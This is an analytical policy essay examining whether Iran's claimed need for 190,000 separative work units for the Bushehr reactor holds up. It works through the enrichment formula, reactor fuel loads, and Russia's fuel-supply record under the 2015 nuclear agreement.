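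Iranian officials presented the future growth as a success. In July 2015 Araghchi said that Tehran would never accept extending the restrictions beyond ten years, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iran Rejects Nuclear Curbs Beyond 10 Years* (2015). *Key Iranian Negotiator* (Daoud, 2015) reports that he told the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, that Iran could reach 190,000 SWU within fifteen years using IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges.

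Araghchi gave parliament a much larger figure. He said Iran would have a million SWU between the fourteenth and fifteenth years, enough for five or six reactors, according to United with Israel's *Iran Plans to Proceed with Nuclear Development, Iranian Minister Confirms*. United with Israel is an advocacy site, but its article cites Iran's state news agency.

The production limits make both figures implausible. If the limits applied until year 15, as the Institute for Science and International Security believed, Iran could have made about 1,400 machines of each type by then. These would provide about 27,000 SWU a year by the institute's performance estimates, and only about 48,000 even by the highest Iranian claims for the two models. Iran would have had to install more than 40,000 IR-2ms or IR-4s in the last two years to get from 27,000 to 190,000 SWU a year.

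Khamenei nevertheless kept the target. In a letter to Rouhani on 21 October 2015, he approved the agreement with nine conditions and called for a plan to reach 190,000 SWU over fifteen years, according to Iran Watch's *Supreme Leader Conditionally Endorses Nuclear Deal* (2015). Fifteen months earlier, Salehi had said that Iran would need this capacity in eight years.

MEMRI, an American organisation that translates Middle Eastern media and opposed the deal, reads the letter as an order to start expanding immediately, which it says "nullifies the declared goal" of the agreement. Iran Watch's summary of the letter mentions only studying and developing a plan. Adding centrifuges in 2015 would have broken the agreement's limits, but planning for the years after they ended would not.

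### Whether the powers recognised Iran's need

One reading of the agreement is that the powers accepted Iran's need but postponed the capacity to meet it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* treats the preface's sentence on gradual evolution as a summary of the whole agreement, in which restrictions lift over time until Iran has a large nuclear industry. Salehi's account of the talks in January 2015 and the negotiator's description of full development after year 13 both support this reading.

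The dates fit this case less well. Iran had based its claim on the Russian contract ending in 2021, but the agreement held it to 5,060 IR-1s until 2026. After that, Iran could expand whether or not it had built a reactor or lost a supplier. The powers had agreed that Iran could one day enrich on a commercial scale, but not that it would need to.

Breakout time explains the capacity limit much better than civilian need does. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the twelve-month target rests on Iran having 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, a stock of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and no uranium hexafluoride enriched to nearly 20 percent. The institute expected breakout time to fall to seven months if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges. Albright had calculated an average of twelve to fourteen months for about 6,000 IR-1s and the same stock, which agreed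 with the American government's calculation.

Breakout time probably also mattered for the later years. In August 2015, after discussions with American and European officials, the institute estimated that Iran would still need six months to break out at year 13. After seeing the plan, it lowered the estimate to four months, dividing the original twelve months by three because capacity would triple.

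Einhorn wrote in 2014 that Khamenei and Rouhani would need a deal they could present at home as protecting Iran's rights and meeting its goals in civilian nuclear energy. The phrase "practical needs" still helped them make that case, and the promise of a commercial programme probably helped more.

But breakout time cannot explain why the limits were to end, since a plant big enough for Bushehr would be as dangerous in 2031 as in 2015. Most likely, the powers chose the initial capacity to give themselves a year's warning, and the expiry dates came from bargaining between Iran, which had wanted limits of less than five years, and the United States, which had wanted about twenty. Iran's civilian need served mostly as an argument for letting it enrich at all and eventually expand, and did not determine how much it could enrich or when.

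### The objection to limits that expire

The main criticism of this compromise was that Iran only had to wait to get a larger capacity. Albright warned the Senate that the agreement might leave Iran with better centrifuges and a shorter breakout time than it had before. He wanted breakout time to fall by no more than a month a year after year 10, so that it would still be seven months at year 15. He also wanted the powers to judge at year 13 whether Iran's programme was peaceful and likely to remain so, before Iran could deploy advanced centrifuges in large numbers.

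*The Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore, Allison and colleagues, 2015) is a guide by experts who disagreed about whether Congress should accept the agreement. They also disagreed about breakout time at year 15. Some thought it would be a few months, as it was in 2015, and others thought it could be a few weeks. After year 15, Iran could within a matter of years build a plant large enough to fuel a power reactor. It could also claim a civilian need for highly enriched uranium, for research reactors or medical isotopes.

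Albright feared that other countries would follow Iran's example. Prince Turki bin Faisal, a former head of Saudi intelligence, was already saying, "Whatever the Iranians have, we will have, too." If Iran could enrich uranium without a clear civilian use for it, its neighbours could ask to do the same.

Supporters replied that Iran's aims might change over fifteen years. Samore and colleagues summarise their argument that a lower risk of war and closer economic ties could weaken the Iranians who favoured a bomb, because building one would jeopardise both. Opponents expected Iran to remain hostile and to use the agreement to legitimise its programme. The experts thought nobody could settle this in advance, but they considered a sudden dash for a bomb unlikely even after year 15, since Iran's declared plants would still be vulnerable to attack.

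Some of the restrictions would also outlast the limits on enrichment. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge rotors for twenty years and uranium ore for twenty-five, and Iran's promise not to build nuclear weapons had no end date. The Institute for Science and International Security, though critical of the plan, acknowledged that Iran's new centrifuges might work badly, or that Iran might give up an uneconomic programme and buy fuel instead.

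Before the agreement, Einhorn argued that any deal should be compared with the alternatives, not with an ideal. Heavier sanctions might lose international support, and military strikes would set the programme back only temporarily. Permanent limits were probably not available, because Salehi insisted that Iran set the last step.

This is a good reason to accept temporary limits, but not to let them expire without any test. The powers argued in 2014 that Iran did not need a large plant because it could buy fuel abroad. If Russia was still supplying Bushehr in 2031, the same argument would apply, yet Iran could expand without answering it. Albright's proposal would have closed this gap, but it would also have let the powers prolong the limits indefinitely by withholding their approval. Iran might have trusted an independent body more to give that approval. The IAEA was to check every year that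 Iran's enrichment matched its plan, but it had no mandate to judge whether the plan matched a need.

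## How much separative work one Bushehr reactor needs

Iranian officials said that a year's fuel for Bushehr took 190,000 SWU, while most outsiders estimated about 100,000. No one was responsible for judging Iran's needs, but anyone could check the figure. The same formula can give either result, depending on the tonnage of fuel, its enrichment and the tails assay, all of which are open to choice or error.

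### The formula

An enrichment plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns out a mass P of enriched product and a mass W of waste. The share of uranium-235 is xf in the feed, xp in the product and xw in the waste, so xw is the tails assay. These shares are fractions, with 4 percent written as 0.04. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium of either kind, which gives two equations:

F = P + W

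F·xf = P·xp + W·xw

Together they give the feed needed for a given amount of product:

F = P·(xp − xw) / (xf − xw)

The separative work is then:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and masses in kilograms give a result in SWU. V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how well sorted the material is. The separative work is the value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the feed. Waste with very little uranium-235 is also well sorted, so a lower tails assay takes more work.

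### Thirty tonnes of 4 percent fuel

Salehi put Bushehr's fuel need at 30 tonnes a year. Suppose the fuel contains 4 percent uranium-235, the natural uranium feed 0.711 percent and the tails 0.20 percent.

1. The feed is 30 × (0.04 − 0.002) / (0.00711 − 0.002), or 223.1 tonnes. Subtracting the product leaves 193.1 tonnes of waste.
2. The value function is 2.924 for the product, 6.188 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed.
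3. Multiplying each value by its mass in kilograms gives about 87,700 for the product, 1,194,800 for the waste and 1,086,200 for the feed.
4. The separative work is 87,700 + 1,194,800 − 1,086,200, or about 196,000 SWU.

Iran's figure is therefore possible for a single reactor, if one accepts these inputs. Changing only the tails assay gives the following results.

| Tails assay | Natural uranium needed | Separative work |
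|---|---|---|
| 0.20 percent | 223 tonnes | 196,000 SWU |
| 0.25 percent | 244 tonnes | 175,000 SWU |
| 0.30 percent | 270 tonnes | 158,000 SWU |

A lighter and less enriched load takes much less separative work. By the same calculation, 22 tonnes of 3.5 percent fuel with tails of 0.30 percent requires 171 tonnes of natural uranium and about 95,000 SWU.

### Where the gap comes from

The next table starts from the low result and changes one input at a time until it reaches the high one.

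| Input changed | Separative work | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None: 22 tonnes, 3.5 percent, tails of 0.30 percent | 95,000 SWU | |
| 30 tonnes of fuel | 130,000 SWU | 35,000 SWU |
| Enrichment of 4 percent | 158,000 SWU | 28,000 SWU |
| Tails of 0.20 percent | 196,000 SWU | 38,000 SWU |

The amount of SWU each change adds depends on the order of the changes, because each one multiplies the result of those before it. Lowering the tails first would add only 24,000 SWU, and raising the tonnage last would add 52,000. In proportion, the heavier load adds 36 percent, the richer fuel 22 percent and the lower tails 24 percent, so tonnage has the largest effect. Together the three changes double the SWU requirement, although none of the inputs looks extreme.

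Unlike the other two inputs, the tails assay, which is the share of uranium-235 left in the plant's waste, does not affect how well the reactor runs. The operator chooses it by weighing the price of uranium against the price of enrichment. With uranium at $63 a kilogram, the 2014 market price that Heinonen cited for the Belfer Center, and enrichment at $100 per SWU, the cheapest choice is about 0.28 percent. With uranium at $130 a kilogram, the top of the range for Iran's own uranium, it falls to 0.20 percent. Iran could therefore have had a sound economic reason to choose a low assay, although enrichment in IR-1s cost far more than $100 per SWU, which pushes the cheapest choice back up.

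Tonnage and enrichment, by contrast, depend on each other. A reactor must produce a certain amount of heat each year, and more enriched fuel can produce more heat per tonne before it is spent. An estimate that assumes higher enrichment should therefore normally assume a lower tonnage. One that combines high tonnage with high enrichment probably counts some of the same energy twice.

### What the Iranian calculation assumed

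According to The Iran Primer, NuclearEnergy.ir calculated its figure of 190,738 SWU step by step. The Iran Primer's summary gives the total but not the steps. Adding the 10 percent for waste would have raised the total to about 210,000 SWU.

Several sets of inputs give 190,738 SWU. For 30 tonnes of fuel, one set is 4 percent enrichment with tails of 0.21 percent, and another is just under 4.6 percent enrichment with tails of 0.30 percent. The first would use about 230 tonnes of natural uranium, and the second would use 311. The second is closer to the 300 tonnes of uranium a year that Salehi said in June 2018 would be needed for 190,000 SWU, according to IRNA's *190,000 SWUs feasible in 10 months*.

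If all three of Salehi's figures are exact (30 tonnes of fuel, 190,000 SWU and 300 tonnes of natural uranium), only an enrichment of 4.5 percent and tails of 0.29 percent satisfy the equations. He gave the figures years apart and presumably rounded them, so this is a reconstruction of what the AEOI may have done. But the numbers fit together well enough to suggest that Iranian engineers did a real calculation, with ordinary tails. On this account, the gap with the low estimate comes almost entirely from the heavier load, which adds 36 percent, and the richer fuel, which adds 44 percent, rather than from the tails.

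The 30-tonne figure may have come from earlier Iranian planning. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Iran's Fuel Fabrication*, cite a 2009 report by Iran's state news agency that a new factory at Isfahan would make 30 tonnes a year of fuel enriched to 5 percent for reactors of Bushehr's general type. They doubted that the factory could do so. Russia's first refuelling shipment for Bushehr also weighed 30 tonnes, according to Interfax's *Russia sends fuel for Iran reactor* (2011). Either number could have become Iran's standard figure for a year's fuel without anyone checking how much the reactor used.

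### The outside estimates

Outsiders did not all make the same assumptions either.

| Estimate | Stated assumptions | SWU a year for Bushehr |
|---|---|---|
| NuclearEnergy.ir | No allowance for 10 percent waste | 190,738 |
| Holdren | A typical large reactor using 20 tonnes at 5 percent, tails of 0.30 percent | About 150,000 |
| Nicoullaud | A quarter to a third of the fuel for three reactors | 90,000 to 120,000 |
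| Glaser and colleagues | 27 tonnes at 3.5 percent | About 100,000 |
| Hibbs | 910 megawatts, running as a commercial plant would | About 100,000 |

Nicoullaud's range of 90,000 to 120,000 SWU rests on a single estimate of 120,000 SWU per reactor. The higher figure covers a third of the fuel for three reactors, which is one reactor's worth, and the lower covers a quarter, which is three-quarters of one reactor's worth. He also wrote that Iran had used about 40,000 SWU to produce nine tonnes of enriched uranium, a third of Bushehr's annual load, which again implies 120,000 SWU for a full load. He attributed the difference from Iran's figure to "different modes of calculation" but did not explain them.

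The estimate by Glaser and colleagues is slightly low for its own inputs. Producing 27 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, with tails of 0.30 percent, would take 117,000 SWU. The group may have used tails of 0.40 percent, as it did for research-reactor fuel in the same article, which would lower the result to 98,000 SWU. Or the 27 tonnes, a figure the group took from the AEOI, may have been the weight of the finished fuel, which is uranium dioxide and about 12 percent oxygen by weight. In that case, the fuel contained just under 24 tonnes of uranium and required about 103,000 SWU.

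Hibbs gave the reactor's power but not the fuel tonnage, enrichment or tails assay, so nobody can reproduce his calculation. He meant the figure as an approximation, and it agrees with the Princeton one.

Holdren's estimate is the most favourable to Iran of the outside estimates. He calculated it for a modern 1,000-megawatt reactor using fuel enriched to 5 percent, and applied it to Bushehr because the two are about the same size. It gets some support from his figures for American reactors, which use about 15 million SWU a year for 97,000 megawatts, equivalent to 141,000 SWU for a plant of Bushehr's 915 megawatts. But those reactors use more highly enriched fuel than Bushehr did in 2014, and a plant that runs for more of the year also needs more enrichment.

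### What the reactor loads

A better way to settle the matter is to look at how much fuel Bushehr uses. Its core holds 163 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods, and operators replace about a third of them at each refuelling. In June 2014 the plant's director, Hossein Derakhshandeh, said that 54 had to be changed every year, according to Niayesh's *Iran finalizes fuel change process in Bushehr NPP*. The Russian builder also gave a figure of 54 for the first refuelling, in TASS's *Bushehr NPP No. 1 reaches full capacity after fuel reload*, on 8 July, the same day Salehi told journalists that the reactor needed 190,000 SWU a year.

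The weight of those 54 assemblies is less clear, because published figures mix up uranium, uranium dioxide and perhaps whole assemblies. *رویکردی جدید به محاسبات فرسایش سوخت راکتور VVER-1000* (خزائی, متاجی کجوری and زارعی بیناباج, 2016), a paper for a nuclear conference at the University of Yazd, uses the reactor's safety report and gives the first core as about 70.3 tonnes of uranium, or 79.8 tonnes as oxide. On that basis, 54 assemblies contain 23.3 tonnes of uranium.

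A second Iranian paper, *Fuel with advanced burnable absorbers design for the BNPP reactor core*, by Papi, Khoshahval and colleagues, gives the reactor's heat output as 3,000 megawatts, the length of its first fuel cycle as 292 days, and the heat produced per tonne of uranium over that cycle as 12.61 gigawatt-days. Dividing the total heat by the heat per tonne gives 69.5 tonnes of uranium in the core, within about 1 percent of the other paper's figure.

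The uranium oxide in the 54 assemblies weighs 26.4 tonnes. This is almost certainly the "27 tonnes" in Iranian statements, including one by the AEOI's deputy head in January 2014 (Niayesh 2014, in *Official*). Enrichment calculations need the weight of the uranium alone, so putting 27 tonnes into the formula overstates the work by about 16 percent.

Salehi's figure of 30 tonnes overstates the yearly need further. Thirty tonnes of uranium would fill about 70 assemblies. If 54 assemblies last for roughly 300 days at full power, the interval the builder reported before the first refuelling, 70 would last for about 386 days, which is more than a year. The Russian shipment of 30 tonnes probably included spares, as the first delivery did, with 17 reserve assemblies among its 180. World Nuclear News' *Fuel loading starts at Bushehr 1* gives the weight of all 180 as some 82 tonnes. At that weight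 per assembly, 30 tonnes would be 66 assemblies, 12 more than one refuelling takes.

The enrichment of the fuel is harder to establish. Assemblies in the first core ranged from 1.6 to 3.62 percent, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran* (2008), so Yurman's figure of about 4.6 percent for the first fuel was too high. The first core is a poor guide to later loads because its less enriched assemblies stand in for fuel that would already be partly used in a running reactor, while all replacement fuel has to last for several cycles. The Arms Control Association's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences* puts the enrichment of the reactor's fuel at about 4 percent, and Glaser and colleagues used 3.5 percent.

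The table gives the separative work for 23.3 tonnes of uranium at these levels, and at the 4.5 percent that Salehi's figures imply.

| Enrichment | Tails of 0.30 percent | Tails of 0.20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 101,000 SWU | 126,000 SWU |
| 4.0 percent | 123,000 SWU | 152,000 SWU |
| 4.5 percent | 145,000 SWU | 179,000 SWU |

With ordinary tails, Bushehr needed between 100,000 and 125,000 SWU a year in 2014. The estimates from Hibbs and the Princeton group were at the bottom of that range, and Nicoullaud's was near the top. An operator determined to save uranium could have justified about 150,000. To reach 190,000 with 4 percent fuel, Iran would have had to lower its tails to about 0.125 percent, well below the 0.2 to 0.4 percent that Holdren describes as usual.

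The AEOI's figures for natural uranium agree with the lower estimates. It reported to the Red Book, the international survey Heinonen used, that Bushehr needed 160 tonnes a year. Enriching that much takes about 90,000 SWU if the tails are 0.30 percent, and about 140,000 if they are 0.20 percent. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* reports that in April 2017 the AEOI said Bushehr's first two reactors and two others would together require 600 tonnes a year, or 150 tonnes each. Fourteen months later Salehi, the AEOI's head, wanted 300 tonnes to go with the 190,000 SWU.

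Bushehr's later move to a newer Russian fuel called TVS-2M, reported in World Nuclear News' *Iran's Bushehr I changes to TVS-2M fuel*, helps Iran's case a little. The column of fuel in each new rod is 15 centimetres longer, and the fuel is generally more enriched. By Papi and colleagues' figures, a third of a core would contain about 24.6 tonnes of uranium. If all of it were enriched to 4.5 percent, it would take some 153,000 SWU with tails of 0.30 percent. But the new fuel is meant to run longer between refuellings. In the same paper, the first cycle lasts 365 days instead of 292, so the separative work per year of operation would rise by less than the work per load.

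### Salehi's centrifuges

Salehi had said in April 2014 that 50,000 first-generation centrifuges would make Bushehr's 30 tonnes. By the same formula, 30 tonnes would take at least about 109,000 SWU, or 2.2 for each machine, even if the fuel was only 3.5 percent and the tails a wasteful 0.40 percent. At the 0.7 to 1 SWU that Glaser and colleagues estimate for the IR-1, the 50,000 machines would make between 7 and 9 tonnes a year of 4 percent fuel with ordinary tails.

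The number may have been based more on the size of Natanz than on Bushehr's fuel needs. The two underground halls at Natanz hold about 50,000 machines, and Glaser and colleagues note that fuelling Bushehr with IR-1s would need a second plant of the same size. Trend reported Salehi as describing what Natanz must have "if the Natanz facility is to meet Bushehr's annual fuel need". He may have assumed that filling Natanz with centrifuges would be enough.

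Salehi's "eight years" in the same remarks also seems to come from a different calculation than the one he made later. Iran had seven or eight tonnes of enriched uranium and, by the figure he gave Tasnim the following January, was making 2.5 tonnes a year. At that rate, it would take about nine years to accumulate the rest of a 30-tonne load. Nicoullaud did a similar calculation and got eight years. So in April Salehi was probably saying how long Iran would need to accumulate one year's fuel with the machines it was running, a much smaller goal than building a plant that could make that much every year.

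An unnamed official was closer to the truth in saying that each power plant would need at least 100,000 IR-1s. That many machines would provide 70,000 to 100,000 SWU, and Glaser and colleagues calculated the same number of centrifuges. The demand was technically sound, although Kimball and Davenport had good reasons to reject it as a negotiating position.

In July Salehi divided 190,000 by 24 SWU per machine, which gives about 7,900, and told ISNA that Iran needed "more than 7,000" centrifuges. The figure of 24 is doubtful. The AEOI said in 2017 that its most advanced model, the IR-8, had about 20 times the capacity of an IR-1. The World Nuclear Association puts most of Iran's IR-1s at 0.71 SWU a year, so an IR-8 would do about 14, and 190,000 SWU would take about 13,400 machines. If Salehi was counting kilograms of uranium hexafluoride instead of uranium, his 24 would equal about 16 SWU,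 and he would need about 11,700. Either number would fit inside Natanz, so a plant for Bushehr was feasible on paper once Iran had a machine of this class. If the reactor needed closer to 120,000 SWU, the plant would have required between 7,400 and 8,500 machines, which is roughly the number Salehi gave.

### Too much for one reactor and too little for a fleet

King's College London found Iran's figure of 190,000 separative work units odd because it was too high for Bushehr and too low for a fleet of reactors. The fuel calculation mostly explains this. Iran's officials said they were calculating for one reactor, and one reactor would need that much if it took a large load of fuel at a relatively high enrichment level.

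Another possible explanation is that the figure covers two reactors. By the lowest outside estimates, two reactors would need 190,000 SWU, and 300 tonnes of natural uranium is twice the AEOI's usual figure for one. Iran was negotiating with Russia for two more reactors at Bushehr, so planning for a second one would have been reasonable. But the match is more likely a coincidence, because no Iranian official is on record explaining the number this way, and Salehi repeatedly tied it to 30 tonnes for the existing plant.

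King's College London also compared the demand with analysts' projections for 2020 of other countries' enrichment programmes, and called it "actually very small". Other figures support this. The table includes the reference plant that Goldston and colleagues used, and the last column gives each capacity as a multiple of 190,000 SWU.

| Plant or requirement | SWU a year | Multiple of Iran's figure |
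|---|---|---|
| An addition planned in 2001 at Lanzhou, China | 500,000 | 2.6 |
| Goldston and colleagues' reference commercial plant | 4 million | 21 |
| Eurodif's plant in France, which closed in 2012 | 10.8 million | 57 |
| All American power reactors | 15 million | 79 |

The Lanzhou figure, from the WISE Uranium Project, covered a single extension to the site, but the comparison is only partly relevant to what Iran needed. Any plant built for one reactor would look small beside plants that serve dozens. A plant's size relative to the industry also doesn't affect how fast it could make material for a bomb, since that takes a few thousand SWU regardless of what other countries have built.

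Brazil is a closer comparison. Like Iran, it has its own enrichment plant and no nuclear weapons, and it developed its centrifuges over several decades with future power reactors in mind. In 2014 those centrifuges met about 5 percent of the country's enrichment demand, according to Hibbs, and Brazil bought the rest abroad. Iran's operating centrifuges could have met between 5 and 10 percent of Bushehr's demand.

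Iran's 10 percent stake in Eurodif, which dated from the 1970s, entitled it to a tenth of the French plant's output, but Eurodif never delivered any of it. At full capacity, Iran's share would have been 1.08 million SWU a year, enough for five reactors like Bushehr at Iran's estimate of 190,000 SWU each, or about nine at 120,000.

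## Whether Iran could rely on foreign fuel, or make its own

Enriching a year's fuel for the Bushehr reactor takes at least 100,000 SWU. In 2014 Russia was doing all of that work, and Iran would have to take it over only if Russia stopped. Iran's own need was therefore either close to zero or at least 100,000 SWU a year, depending on how far it could trust Russia to keep supplying the fuel.

### What Russia had promised

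Iranian officials said Russia's contract to fuel the Bushehr reactor would end in 2021 or 2022. Esfandiary and Tabatabai wrote that no clause covered the reactor's fuel after 2021, while Hibbs cited a Russian commitment to supply fuel for the reactor's whole life, as did Kimball and Davenport. These accounts conflict because Russia made some of its promises in an agreement with the Iranian government and others in a commercial contract.

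The governments signed their agreement on 25 August 1992. Article 5 of the Russian text commits Russian organisations to supply fuel, as finished assemblies, for as long as the plant operates. Article 6 leaves the terms to later contracts and requires Iran to pay in convertible currency. The agreement sets no price, quantity or delivery date, and no penalty for failing to deliver. The parties must consult each other if war or anything else outside their control interrupts the work, and must also settle disputes by consultation, without a court or an arbitrator.

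Russia and Iran must have thought Article 5 applied to Bushehr-1. In 2005 they amended the article to make Iran return its spent fuel, according to *Protocol amending Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation*, an entry in the UN legal database FAOLEX. Bushehr-1 was the only power reactor Russia was building in Iran at the time. Whether the article covers it is not otherwise obvious, because the 1992 agreement was for medium-sized reactors and Russia took on the existing 1,000-megawatt unit only in a contract of January 1995.

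Ter-Oganov, in *Russian-Iranian nuclear cooperation*, dates the first fuel contract, a ten-year deal, to August 1995. It did not cover spent fuel, which Russian law then barred from entering Russia. In December 2002 Russia's atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, announced a new text that would require Russia to supply the fuel and Iran to return it after use. He hoped to sign within a month, according to Interfax's *Russia, Iran seal contract on nuclear fuel supplies for Bushehr plant*. Signing took two years because Iran did not want to return used fuel without being paid for it, the World Nuclear Association reports.

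Hibbs noted that the contract in force in 2014 covered only the first ten years of operation. The reactor started up in May 2011, but Russia did not hand it over to Iran until September 2013, so the ten years could end in 2021 or as late as 2023. This may be why Iranian officials gave different end dates.

Esfandiary and Tabatabai were therefore right about the contract but overlooked the agreement. Kimball and Davenport were right that Russia had committed itself for the reactor's lifetime, but Iran would get no fuel without a contract. Russia could have acknowledged Article 5 and still asked for a price or political condition that Iran would not accept.

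### What happened when the contract was due to end

In April 2018 the AEOI signed a contract supplement under which TVEL, the Russian manufacturer, would switch Bushehr to a newer type of fuel, according to World Nuclear News. Nuclear Engineering International's *New design fuel for Iran's NPP* gives 2020 as the planned date. Changing the fuel then would have made little sense if either side had expected deliveries to stop a year later.

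Russia flew two cargoes of nuclear fuel to Iran in April 2020. Press TV (2020) reports that they weighed 38 tons, more than one ordinary reload, although the Iranian spokesman it quotes mentioned only generating electricity the following year.

In December 2021, as the ten years were running out, Mohammad Eslami, then head of the AEOI, said he hoped to start using Iranian fuel at Bushehr. In *Iran Tells Russia It Wants To Use Domestic Nuclear Fuel*, Sinaiee (2021) quotes him as saying this would depend on "the plans and contracts we will sign" with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Eslami complained that Rosatom was 23 months late with two new reactors at the site, but not that it was refusing to sell fuel.

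It is unclear whether Iran and Russia signed a new fuel contract or extended the old one. But Iran had justified its claim by citing the danger that Russia would stop supplying fuel for Bushehr, and when the contract came up for renewal, it was Iran that asked to change the arrangement.

### Russia's record as a supplier

Russia's record is much worse for the years before the reactor started than for the years after.

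| Date | Fuel for Bushehr |
|---|---|
| March 2002 | First delivery originally due |
| May 2003 | Russia makes delivery conditional on full IAEA inspections |
| April 2005 | First core ready for shipment |
| December 2007 to January 2008 | Russia delivers the first core in eight shipments |
| August 2015 | TVEL prepares a reload for September |
| June 2017 | TVEL agrees to deliver reserve fuel |
| April 2020 | Russia delivers two cargoes by air |

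The first core arrived nearly six years late. Officials blamed payment disputes, but Fox News' *Russia Makes First Nuclear Fuel Shipment to Iranian Plant; Critics Object* reports that many observers thought Russia was also unhappy with Iran's resistance to calls for more openness. Ter-Oganov cites two Russian experts, Vladimir Orlov and Alexander Vinnikov, who believed Moscow had decided in 2002 or 2003 not to hurry the plant and to give technical reasons for the delay.

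Iran could reasonably conclude that Russia used Bushehr as leverage. Esfandiary and Tabatabai add that Moscow had used gas as leverage against its neighbours, including Ukraine, by cutting off supplies or threatening to. However, Iran lost electricity because of the slow construction rather than the late fuel, since the reactor was not ready to run until 2011.

The fuel came once the plant was running, but another weakness of relying on a foreign supplier is that financial sanctions can block payment even to a willing one. When TVEL delivered fuel in August 2015, it had just opened accounts at an Iranian bank with a branch in Russia to make sure that it was paid and could deliver on time, according to The Hans India's *TVEL Fuel Company supplies nuclear fuel to the Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant* (2015).

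### Eurodif

Iran's main grievance about foreign fuel predates the Islamic Republic's dealings with Russia. In 1974 the Shah's government lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1.18 billion to build the Eurodif enrichment plant and acquired a 10 percent stake in it, but Iran never received any uranium from that stake.

Sources disagree about whose fault this was. The Stimson Center writes that the Europeans reneged after the 1979 revolution and took more than a decade to compensate Iran. The World Nuclear Association writes that the new Iranian government itself cancelled its agreements with Eurodif in 1979 and stopped paying. It had also stopped paying the German company building Bushehr and cancelled two French reactors, so it had no use for the fuel.

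Iran has a better case about 1991. France repaid the loan with interest that year, but Iran still held its shares. Iran had revived its nuclear plans and asked for its part of the output, and France refused, citing political sanctions. Iran had no working power reactor then, so again it lost no electricity, but it learned that owning part of a plant in another country gave it no control over deliveries.

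Heinonen, writing for the Belfer Center, said that no country had ever lost electricity because its fuel supply was interrupted. Esfandiary and Tabatabai, who thought Iran's worries were reasonable, also knew of no foreign supplier that had broken a contract to deliver enriched fuel. But few buyers have had as many governments trying to isolate them as Iran has, so this record offers only limited reassurance.

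### The Tehran reactor

Iran's other example is the small research reactor in Tehran. The United States built it and stopped supplying its fuel after the revolution, according to PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010). Argentina then sold Iran 116 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which the reactor began using in about 1993. By 2009 this fuel was running out.

Albright (2009) notes in *Annual Future Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Requirements for the Tehran Research Reactor* that no other country had been willing to sell Iran more fuel. The reactor was running at 3 megawatts instead of 5, partly for lack of fuel. Argentina was an unlikely source because it accused Iran of involvement in the bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires. Iran seems to have made little effort to persuade Argentina.

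On 1 October 2009, at talks in Geneva, the six powers offered a swap. Iran would send abroad 1,200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent. Russia would enrich it further, France would make it into fuel, and Iran would get back about 120 kilograms of uranium at just under 20 percent. Albright estimated that this would run the reactor for 6 to 13 years at full power. By coincidence, 1,200 kilograms was also about the amount that could be enriched into material for one crude bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Fuel Negotiations*. Its removal would therefore gain the powers time as well as goodwill.

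The swap failed over how much uranium Iran would hand over at once, and where. The powers wanted a single shipment, while Iran wanted several smaller exchanges that would let it keep most of its stock for longer. The Stimson Center blames infighting in Iran and pressure for sanctions in the West. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent. That May it agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send the same 1,200 kilograms to Turkey. By then it had already moved 1,950 kilograms to its pilot plant for further enrichment, so it would still have had a good deal of uranium after the shipment. That deal also failed.

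NuclearEnergy.ir, the quasi-official website that defended the 190,000 SWU, said Iran had to make its own fuel because it was denied foreign supplies, according to The Iran Primer. That is true of the years before October 2009. After that, Iran had an offer but rejected its terms, which required it to give up the stockpile it regarded as its insurance, when a normal customer would have paid money.

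Iran then produced far more 20 percent uranium than the reactor could use. The AEOI said in August 2011 that Iran already had more than the reactor needed, but Iran kept producing it for over two years. The fuel shortage was real, but it does not explain why Iran produced so much.

In *Establishing the Right Precedent in Supplying Fuel to Iran*, Perkovich and Goldschmidt (2009) hoped that the swap would be a model for meeting Iran's larger fuel needs, in which Iran would send uranium abroad and get it back as finished fuel. The swap's failure made each side more suspicious of such exchanges.

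### Why enriched uranium is not yet fuel

An enrichment plant produces uranium hexafluoride, which no reactor can use as fuel. A second plant has to convert it into uranium dioxide powder, press and bake the powder into ceramic pellets, seal the pellets in metal tubes to make fuel rods, and fix the rods into assemblies. A Bushehr assembly holds 312 rods and has to stay intact for several years in very hot cooling water under high pressure. A leaking rod releases radioactive material into the water.

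Hibbs argued in July 2014 that Iran had built up its enrichment while neglecting these later steps, so enriching without Russian cooperation would give Bushehr no security of supply. In his March article, he had written that Iran had no Russian licence to make the fuel, and no right to use the designs of the fuel assemblies and the reactor's internal parts or the specifications of the fuel material. It also had no quality-assurance programme for power-reactor fuel. Rosatom, he wrote, wanted to sell reactors around the world and would never let Iran load home-made fuel without safety assurances and cover for legal liability. If Iran loaded it anyway, it could lose the Russian safety guarantee, as Nicoullaud pointed out.

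NuclearEnergy.ir responded to most of these objections. It said Iran could avoid infringing Russia's rights by making tiny changes to existing fuel designs, and could test the result by irradiating it in the Tehran reactor. Iran already had experience making and testing assemblies for Arak, and had made fuel for the Tehran reactor after being refused a supply.

The legal part of this answer may be sound, but it makes the technical part harder. Engineers trust the Russian fuel because it has run for years in many reactors of this type. The more Iran changed the design to make it legally its own, the less of that experience would apply. Even when TVEL moved Bushehr to a newer version of TVEL's own fuel, Russian specialists had to do calculations and prepare the safety case for Iran's regulator, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

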